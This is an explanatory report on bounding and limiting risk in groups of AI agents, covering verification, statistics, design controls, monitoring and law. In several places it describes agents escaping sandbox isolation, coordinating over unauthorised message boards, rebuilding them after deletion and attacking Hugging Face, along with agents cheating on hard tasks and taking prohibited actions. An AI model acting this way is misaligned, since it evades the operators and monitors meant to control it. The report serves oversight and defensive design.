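The probability that at least one agent in a group fails is at most the sum of the agents' individual failure probabilities. This is called the union bound. For ten agents that each fail 2% of the time, the bound is 20%. If the failures are independent, the exact figure is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) adds a checker that catches a share d of the errors, which lowers the bound to np(1 − d) for n agents that each fail with probability p. A checker that catches three quarters of the errors lowers the bound in this example to 5%.

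The union bound holds however the failures are related, because the sum counts any overlap more than once:

| How ten agents' failures are related | At least one fails | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| Never two at once | 20% | 0% |
| Independent | 18% | about 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| Always together | 2% | 2% |

Correlation is dangerous when agents serve as backups for one another, because it makes them more likely to fail together. Suppose an agent errs on 2% of tasks and the checker backing it up misjudges 2%. If these events are independent, an error gets through on 0.04% of tasks. With a correlation of 0.3, Banu's formula gives 0.63%, about 16 times as many. Banu cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Testers should therefore measure what share of the agents' actual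 errors a checker catches.

The probabilities in the sum must also be measured while the agents are working in the group. Wu and colleagues' agents rarely took prohibited actions in normal tasks, but did so at least 40% of the time when they found a record of unsafe work in progress. With ten agents at 40%, the bound is 400%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%. *Worse Together* (2026) found that just giving each user a separate agent can create coordination problems that harm the group's results.

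Even correct failure rates bound only the chance that some member fails, and the two cleaners lost the document although neither failed. Bounding the chance of such a loss also requires a proof that the group is safe whenever every member does its part. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning, because each member guarantees something on the assumption that the others behave in a certain way. Each cleaner has to assume that the other copy will not disappear between its check and its deletion, and a lock that lets only one cleaner work at a time can ensure this. The chance that cleaning loses the document is then at most the chance that either cleaner breaks its rule plus the chance that the lock fails.

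### When disturbances die out

Engineers can rule out runaway feedback without predicting exactly what a system will do. A component's gain is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. According to the small-gain theorem, a loop of two components is stable if the product of their gains is below 1. *Diversity and Interaction Quality of a Heterogeneous Multi-Agent System* (2025) applies this theorem to the synchronisation of agents.

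Suppose two agents keep revising their sales forecasts in response to each other. One moves its forecast by at most 0.8 units for every unit the other moves, and the other by at most 1.1. The product of these limits, called gains, is 0.88, so an error of 10 units comes back as at most 8.8, then 7.7, and fades, even though one agent can amplify it. *Compositional small-gain and small-phase stability analysis* (2026) explains that the calculation for a longer loop multiplies all the gains. A product above 1 does not prove that the loop is unstable, because the agents may rarely react as strongly as their gains allow.

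A similar argument covers agents that respond to the whole group. If each round of responses is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two states of the group closer together by at least a fixed factor, every starting state leads to the same final state. For majority-following agents, the average response to a lead of m is tanh(βm), where β is the majority force. The slope of this curve is at most β, so the responses form a contraction if β is below 1. The difference between the leads of two large groups with different starting points then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−(1−β)t), where t is the number of updates per agent. With β = 0.8, it falls to 1% of its initial size within about 23 updates per agent.

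Adding a bias towards one option shifts the curve sideways without making it steeper. A large group with β below 1 therefore has no hysteresis and cannot get stuck on an opinion that somebody planted, whatever its bias. The argument also works when agents see only their neighbours. If everyone has k neighbours, changing one agent's opinion alters each neighbour's next choice with a probability of at most β/k, causing at most β further changes on average. This average is the reproduction number of a change of opinion, so it stays below 1 when β is below 1. The condition is stricter than necessary on a square grid, where a lasting majority requires a β of about 1.76.

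A stable final state can still be a bad one. With β = 0.8 and a bias of 0.5 towards a harmful option, an agent that sees an even split picks that option 69% of the time, but the group settles with 88% of its members choosing it.

Recent models often fail the condition. In Itkin's retest, the newer models failed it with a β of about 1.9 or more. Fukushima's measurements show that Llama 3.1 8B also fails the condition for messages. When an agent sees eight messages, replacing a wrong one with a correct one changes its chance of being right by up to 20 percentage points. The eight influences add up to about 1.6, so the argument cannot rule out a second stable state, and groups of this model did sometimes have two.

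### Proofs for any number of agents

A model checker is a program that explores every state a finite model can reach. It either proves that a property holds or finds a sequence of steps that violates it, such as both cleaners looking before either deletes. It normally checks one group size at a time, and the work grows quickly with the number of agents, since 100 agents with ten states each have 10¹⁰⁰ joint states.

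A short argument can sometimes prove a property for groups of every size. Suppose there are n copies and n cleaners, and each cleaner looks and deletes in one uninterrupted step. A cleaner deletes a copy only while another exists, so no cleaner can delete the last one. For more complicated rules, researchers look for a cutoff, a group size beyond which no further checking is needed because the result for groups up to that size holds for all larger ones. The general problem of checking every size is undecidable, and *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) notes that a cutoff does not always exist.

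A related question is whether a property appears once a group is large enough. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015), define an emergence threshold as a number t such that every swarm of t or more agents has the property. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the few agents that the property mentions, and replace all the others by the set of states that at least one of them occupies.
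2. Follow every possible course of events in this smaller model, stopping when cycles have repeated often enough to make no further difference to the property.
3. Count how many agents a swarm needs to produce all these courses of events.
4. Check one swarm of that size. The answer holds for every larger swarm.

They applied it to the Beta algorithm, in which robots turn around when they lose contact with a neighbour, on a grid of 25 cells. The property they checked was that every robot knows it will eventually be permanently connected to all the others. The count came to 16. A swarm of 16 robots does not have the property, and neither does any larger swarm, so adding robots will never guarantee a stable cluster. Simulations could not have established this, because they cover only finitely many swarm sizes.

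The first step works because each robot reacts to which actions nearby robots take, not to how many robots take them. Agents that follow a majority have to count, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2016), in *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, tracked the share of agents in each state, rounded to a finite set of values. In their example, robots chose between two sites, one twice as good as the other, by following the majority in random groups of 25. Their tool took about five seconds to report that swarms much larger than 25 always agree on the better site.

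The result about the better site cannot hold from every starting state that the definitions allow. If all the robots start out favouring the worse site, every majority favours it too, and the rules never make a robot switch. An automatic proof covers only the model and starting states it is given. This model also replaces chance with average behaviour, so it leaves out unlucky runs. Lomuscio and Pirovano's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* includes probabilities, but its procedure cannot settle every case.

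The same approach can bound how many faulty members a group can tolerate. In *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2017) calculated the ratio of faulty to working robots below which another clustering algorithm still meets its specification. An operator would also want to know the ratio of committed agents to other agents below which the committed agents can't overturn a convention.

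### How far can averages be trusted?

The mean-field approximation leaves out chance, and theorems describe the resulting error. *Differential Equation Approximations for Population Games using Elementary Probability* (2023) states that, for any fixed margin of error and period of time, the probability that the group strays from the equation by more than that margin during that period approaches zero as the group grows. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, as the usual rate at which the error shrinks under certain regularity conditions, so 100 times as many agents make the error ten times smaller.

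The restriction to a fixed period matters. If a group with β = 1.5 starts evenly split, the equation predicts that it will stay split for ever. In a real group, chance soon produces a lead of roughly 1/√N, which then grows by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.6, with each update per agent. The prediction is badly wrong after about 7 updates per agent in a group of 1,000, and after about 14 in a group of a million, so a thousand times as many agents only doubles how long the equation stays accurate. If β is below 1, errors fade, and the approximation usually stays close however long the group runs.

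The pattern of who influences whom also matters. Sridhar and Kar (2021), in *Mean-field Approximations for Stochastic Population Processes with Heterogeneous Interactions*, prove that one can ignore the network if its matrix of influences has a large spectral gap, which roughly means that opinions mix quickly across the whole group. An approximation that includes the network requires a different condition, which holds more easily when each agent spreads its attention over many others. A long ring of agents meets neither condition. The simple mean-field equation predicts a lasting majority in the ring for any β above 1, but a large ring never has one.

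### What a clean test record proves

Testers can also bound a group's failure rate without any theory of its behaviour. If a group fails in a fraction p of runs, the probability of no failures in 300 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, n runs without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n.

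A run means one run of the whole group, since its members influence one another. Thirty runs of a group of ten agents therefore count as 30, and the limit is about 10%. If testers run each of 30 tasks ten times and the failures depend entirely on the task, the 300 runs can also count as only 30. Runs are also not independent if notes from one remain in a shared database during the next.

The limit applies only to the group size, topology and models tested, and to tasks drawn from the same source. Changing the size alone can change a group's behaviour, as it did for the Llama groups whose preference between two words reversed at six agents. A limit of 1% may also be too high for a busy system, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean runs.

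For rare failures with several stages, testers can need fewer runs if they start some of them from checkpoints. Suppose a failure has four stages, and 10% of the 300 runs from each checkpoint reach the next one. Combining the upper limits for the four stages bounds the failure rate at about 0.04%, while 1,200 runs of the whole task without a failure would bound it at 0.25%. The runs have to start from a fair sample of the states in which real runs reach the checkpoint, or the bound is unreliable. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical certificates for an AI agent that has a limited number of attempts at a multi-step task.

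### What stands in the way with language models

Spera's check needs a complete list of what agents can do, but language-model agents find uses for their tools that nobody has listed. For example, a check based on the intended function of OpenAI's software installation service would have classified the agents in the July 2026 incident as isolated.

Stability proofs need to know the most an agent's output can change when its input changes, which is hard to find when a small change of wording can change the agent's answer. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (2025) avoids searching for this maximum by adding random noise to the numbers an agent receives from its neighbours and recording its most frequent decision. If the agent chooses one option at least 90% of the time under noise with a standard deviation of σ, its most frequent decision stays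 the same for any shift in the numbers of up to about 1.28σ. The guarantee covers a single decision by one agent based on numbers. It does not directly cover text, where the distance between two messages has no obvious meaning, or a long series of decisions by a group.

Cutoffs require a finite model of each agent that is small enough to explore. An agent that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. In this line of work, *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) comes closest to covering such agents. Its method applies to any number of agents that perceive through a neural network, but an ordinary program still determines which actions are available, and the properties concern a limited number of steps. In the paper's example, agents guard a colony. An agent loses one unit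 of health by guarding and regains one by resting, but everyone loses two if nobody guards. If all the agents start with two units and rest, a colony of any size dies in one step.

Statistical bounds are the easiest to apply, because they treat the model as a black box. But *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that a tester cannot count an agent's steps as independent trials, because each step depends on the earlier ones. It also notes that testers must measure the probabilities again if the model is replaced. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes adapting shortcuts for rare failures to language models as an open challenge and proposes a method for single models.

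*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) gives a guarantee for a group. Its agents discuss a question and act only if a lower bound on their reliability is high enough. Otherwise they defer. The chance of a wrong action is at most the sum of three terms: the chance that the calibration is off, the error rate accepted when acting, and an allowance for information lost in summarising the discussion. If these are 5%, 5% and 2%, the limit is 12%. A 10% chance that one of the method's assumptions fails would raise it to 22%. These limits are shares of all questions, so under the 12% limit, a group that acts on half of the questions could be wrong in up to 24% of its actions.

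Proofs about the software around the agents avoid many of these problems. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found two studies that verify multi-agent systems, but both treat the group as a single sequence of steps, so they can miss failures that depend on agents acting at the same time, as with the two cleaners. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) addresses this gap by checking records of what agents did for cases where one relied on outdated information about shared data. It also describes AgentVerify, which assumes the language model could give any answer at each step and checks the finite program that decides what happens next. This can prove that no payment goes out before an approval step has run, whatever the model writes, but not that the approval was sensible.

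## Which design choices and rules limit the risk?

Operators can weaken the mechanisms behind a sudden change without having to prove how a group will behave. They can limit how many agents interact, which agents can contact each other, what stored information they share, how similar they are and how fast they act. They can also change what an agent gains from an action. Useful coordination depends on the same things, so each measure also limits that coordination to some extent.

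### Size, links and shared memory

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), Davenport proposes outlawing large swarms, because people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. A smaller group makes fewer decisions and so introduces fewer errors. But even teams of nine in Srinivasan and colleagues' study neglected safety targets that single agents took more seriously, and newer models follow a majority at any group size. A cap of ten would also have ruled out the team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem. To have any effect, a cap has to limit the number of agents that can influence one another, since truly isolated agents don't act as a group, however many there are.

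Cutting links lowers the reproduction number of a false claim, R = kq, but it also slows the removal of errors. In Zheng and colleagues' search model, the reproduction number of wrong answers is 2(1 − p)^k, which falls as the number of neighbours k rises. If a contact adopts the claim with probability q = 0.18 and a neighbour's report eliminates a wrong answer with probability p = 0.1, the two requirements conflict:

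| Neighbours | R of a false claim | R of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 7 | 1.26 | 0.96 |

No number of neighbours keeps both below 1. An operator could instead restrict what agents send, for example by letting test results through freely and requiring evidence for other claims. If that halved q, the claim's R would be only 0.63 with seven neighbours.

The order in which agents speak can also change what they decide. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, had four agents with different roles judge 5,760 invented credit applications, using open models from 2024. When the agents decided in turn, changing only their order moved the approval rate by at least 28 percentage points for a model with 3 billion parameters and at least 14 points for one with 70 billion. Having the agents vote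 separately, with another agent as judge, removed this effect. But the small model then approved about 98% of all applications, including 95% of those from people with low credit scores. The large model still distinguished between applicants, approving 75% of those with low scores and 90% of those with high scores.

Errors in shared memory can persist after the agents that made them are gone. Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment shows this effect, but it also shows a drawback of removing shared memory, since agents with private stores never managed to combine their halves of a calculation. A milder measure is to keep checked results and let unchecked notes expire. This rule would suit the Fermat team's set-up, which stored proofs in a repository where a grader checked them, and tasks and notes in a separate database.

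### Similarity

Agents that run the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them is less reliable than it looks. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) lists shared base models among the features that make group failures hard to anticipate. Mixing models hardly improved the vote in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, although one would expect it to help.

Mixing models can also let an error spread that would have died out among agents running either model alone, and it lowers accuracy if the second model is weaker. Variety is probably most useful in the checker, since a checker that shares the workers' blind spots misses the errors that matter most. This takes only one or two agents of a different kind, so the rest can keep their shared habits.

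### Speed and trading halts

Slowing the agents lowers R, as correcting them sooner does, because both reduce the number of contacts a mistake reaches before it is corrected. Anthropic warns in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. Telukunta and colleagues state that human capacity for oversight, multiplied by however much software extends it, must match the variety of what the agents do at their busiest. If people can review 60 actions an hour and a team of agents takes 6,000, software has to handle 99% of them.

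A permanent speed limit also delays useful messages, whereas a halt interrupts work only when something looks wrong. Stock markets have used halts on interacting algorithms the longest.

On 6 May 2010, a fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the US regulators' joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the fund's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading algorithms began passing contracts back and forth among themselves, and in 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Then the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds, buyers returned, and the price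 soon began to recover.

This is the best evidence for a short halt, but it comes from one event without a control, and the price might have started rising anyway. The halt also covered only futures. Many individual shares kept collapsing after it, and some traded at one cent.

Later halts had mixed results. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main index fell by 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell by 7%. The market reached both limits on two of the first four days, and the regulator withdrew the rule. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, explains how a halt can make itself more likely. Traders who fear being unable to sell do so before the limit is reached, which pushes the price towards it. On 16 March 2020, US shares hit a 7% limit almost at once and still ended the day about 12% down. A halt can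 interrupt a loop between algorithms, but prices can still fall on bad news when trading resumes.

What an operator does during a halt matters more with agents than with traders. In the futures market, new buyers could arrive during the five-second halt. In the majority-following model, a pause changes nothing, because the group resumes with the same lead and the same pull towards the majority. The operator therefore has to change something during the halt, such as by deleting false notes, adding missing evidence or cutting links. Even that may not be enough, since agents had built new message boards within two days after OpenAI erased the first one in July.

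The Chinese experience may also have a parallel among agents. In July, agents with little budget left took risks because they had little to lose, and agents that expect a halt might reason the same way. Nobody appears to have tested this, but the possibility is a reason not to announce a countdown to a halt.

### Incentives

Changing agents' rewards can remove a reason to coordinate against the operator. Nearly all the tasks discussed on the July board were ones no model had ever solved, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its analysis of the causes. One remedy is to reward an agent for honestly reporting that it cannot do a task.

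Suppose that training gives 1 point for an accepted answer, e points for an honest report of failure and −f for a detected cheat, and that a cheat succeeds with probability c. Reporting failure then pays better than cheating if

e > c − (1 − c)f

If c is 30% and cheating has no penalty, e must exceed 0.3. But then an agent would also do better to give up on any task it has less than a 30% chance of solving honestly, and large teams are mostly meant for such tasks. With a penalty of 0.5, the right-hand side is −0.05, so exiting beats cheating even if it earns no points. The calculation assumes that the agent maximises points, which trained models do only roughly.

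Rewards can also improve coordination that the operator wants, as small rewards for sharing did in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*.

### Staged scaling

An operator who does not know which of these measures a group needs can use staged scaling, which means starting with a few agents and adding more in steps. Before starting, the operator decides which values of the group variables will stop the expansion, and then tracks those variables at every step. The values are set in advance because a team that has already paid for the next step will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

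Suppose a company wants 1,000 agents to handle insurance claims. At each size, it plants a harmless false statement, such as a wrong telephone number, in one agent and counts how many others adopt it directly from that agent. It repeats this 100 times, starting each run with clean memories. The average number of adopters estimates R, and if the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% upper limit is about R + 1.645√(R/100). The company's rule is to expand only if this limit is below 0.8. The figures here are invented:

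| Agents | Direct adopters in 100 runs | Estimated R | Upper limit | Average cascade, 1/(1 − R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 1.4 agents |
| 30 | 42 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 1.7 agents |
| 100 | 58 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 2.4 agents |
| 300 | 74 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 3.8 agents |

The company stops at 300 agents, although errors still die out at that size. R rose by 0.16 in each of the last two steps, so it would probably have reached about 0.9 with 1,000 agents, and the average cascade would then have ten members. The four stages take 44,000 agent runs, less than half the 100,000 needed for the same test at full size.

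Because of the margin below 1, the rule will sometimes stop an expansion even when the true R is well below 1. It does so whenever 67 or more adopters appear, which would happen about 13% of the time at a true R of 0.58. The benefit is that a group with a true R of 0.9 would pass less than 1% of the time.

Planting an error in one agent cannot reveal behaviour that needs support from several agents at once, as in the model by Iacopini and colleagues. The company should therefore also plant the error in, say, 30% of the agents and see whether it fades. After each increase in the number of agents, it should test for hysteresis by going back to the previous number and checking that the old behaviour returns. It should also stop the work at any size if, for example, a message passes through an unapproved channel.

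Staging depends on a change in behaviour showing up before it does serious harm. But a discovery like the one that set off the attack on Hugging Face can spread through a group within hours, whatever the earlier stages showed. Each stage also has to last long enough: a ten-minute trial with 300 agents is too short to show much about the effects of notes that agents will read for a week.

Telukunta and colleagues propose a related rule for agents already in use. A company sets an error budget, say 100 wrong decisions in 10,000, and reduces the agents' autonomy as the budget runs out. If the agents have made 80 errors after 5,000 decisions, they are on course for 160, so people would start approving more of their actions. The rule responds to measured performance, but it guards poorly against rare disasters, because a catastrophic decision and a trivial error count equally against the budget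 unless the company weights errors by severity.

### What developers do now

The most detailed public example is the team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Martin, each agent's sandbox connected to the outside only through a gateway, which passed on requests to the model, the repository and the database. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. Earlier runs had put 100 agents on one shared machine, and more than half had to be stopped or restarted when memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own small virtual machine solved that problem and separated the agents more strictly.

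The team finished with these safeguards in place, using a third as many output tokens as the first proof. The result shows that agents can communicate very freely with each other while their access to the outside world is tightly limited. However, the result comes from a task whose pieces a computer could check, and a single run provides little evidence about rare failures.

Anthropic's general reason for starting with the environment is that agents cannot leak passwords that never enter their sandbox, whatever their motives. A tight boundary also lets people approve fewer individual actions, which recovers some of the lost speed.

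OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after the July incident. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environments the company built before resuming and how it used its strongest models to test them. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This trigger is fixed in advance, like those in staged scaling.

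OpenAI now tracks its research workloads through a central system. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also halts if the system itself fails. At the July board's early rate of about 400 messages an hour, about four messages could be posted in 35 seconds. EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) that monitoring covers all internal uses that involve tools. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI has also brought in four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to assess its models and safeguards from within.

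Most of these measures limit access and speed, and none directly limits how alike the agents are. Telukunta and colleagues found that none of 22 tools for managing agents fully covered risks that arise from groups of agents, and they scored all 35 company deployments in the lowest of five bands. They designed the scale themselves, and they relied on public sources, so the low scores may partly reflect how little companies publish.

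### Proposals for agents with different owners

An operator who runs every agent in a system can cut a link between them or stop the run, but when agents from many companies interact, nobody has that power over all of them.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the dangers by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may miscoordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may cooperate when people do not want them to, which the report calls collusion. It recommends testing agents together, documenting how they interact, building infrastructure such as systems for identifying agents, and settling who is liable when several agents cause harm. Classifying the risk helps in choosing a remedy, since better communication reduces miscoordination but can make collusion easier. Darius and colleagues add systemic cases, such as trading agents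 that destabilise an electricity market by all reacting the same way.

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind (December 2025), starts from the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in one system. It proposes keeping the agents in controlled markets, partly or wholly separated from the human economy, with lasting identities, reputations, audit records and circuit breakers. The design combines most of the measures above. It has not been tried, and experience with trading halts suggests that whether its circuit breakers help would depend on details such as their threshold and coverage.

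Without reliable identification, penalties and reputations will have little effect on agents that can change their names freely. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, compare agents to a hundred fishing boats warned about whales. Ninety turn back, and only the ten that carry on bring home a catch, which gives the other captains a reason to ignore the next warning. If the catch is worth $10,000 and the authorities identify one offender in five, a fine deters only if it is above $50,000. If they identify one in a hundred, it has to exceed $1 million. Agents that can rename themselves freely are close to the second case.

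Someone also has to govern the system. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer to divide the powers among several institutions, as financial markets do. He would judge any arrangement by whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to correct the outcome.

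### What the law covers

Financial law has the most developed rules for interacting programs. The EU's MiFID II requires exchanges to be able to halt trading after a sharp price move, and trading firms to be able to cancel all their algorithms' orders at once. Neither safeguard depends on every algorithm being well designed.

General AI law mostly deals with one system or model at a time. The EU's AI Act has no separate rules for groups of agents. Article 14 requires that people can oversee high-risk systems and intervene. This requirement was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists collusion and miscoordination with other AI systems among the tendencies developers should consider. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to those on the EU market,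 and *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they may not cover the internal model OpenAI blames for the July incident. California's law on frontier models does require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

Competition law generally prohibits agreements to fix prices, so pricing agents that each learn to keep prices high without agreeing to do so may not break any rule.

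The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 before the July incident, treats interacting agents mainly as a reliability problem, because errors can pass from one agent to another. Since the incident, US lawmakers have pushed for mandatory kill switches, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Neither proposal addresses systems whose agents have different owners, where a company's kill switch stops only its own agents.

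### Shape the environment or align each agent?

Bajaj and colleagues take the strongest position in favour of the environment, arguing that interaction topology, not the model's weights, determines safety. Their own results are less one-sided, because only the large model still distinguished good risks from bad in the same parallel arrangement. The choice of model also determined whether a norm spread in Lu and colleagues' discussions.

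Bariach and Law argue, more moderately, that developers should invest as seriously in the environment as in aligning individual agents, though they still call alignment essential. The two are partly interchangeable because R = kq, where k is the number of contacts per agent and q is the chance of adoption. A group with five contacts per agent and a 30% chance of adoption has an R of 1.5. Cutting either the contacts to three or the chance to 18% lowers R to 0.9.

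Removing contacts between agents also removes useful messages, while an agent that rejects only harmful suggestions can still use the helpful ones. But limits on contact are easier to verify, because an operator can count the links if none are hidden, whereas the chance that an agent adopts a claim varies with the model, the claim and its wording. In the July incident, the agents got round their isolation, and their training had sometimes rewarded unauthorised communication, so either a more secure environment or better-aligned agents might have prevented the attack.

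Alignment alone is also limited when agents have different owners. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, a small share of committed agents at the hubs could overturn a convention. The other agents gave way because they adapted to their partners, which is also how they had formed a convention. Making them more stubborn would protect the group but reduce its ability to coordinate, a drawback that a rule about who may occupy the hubs would avoid.
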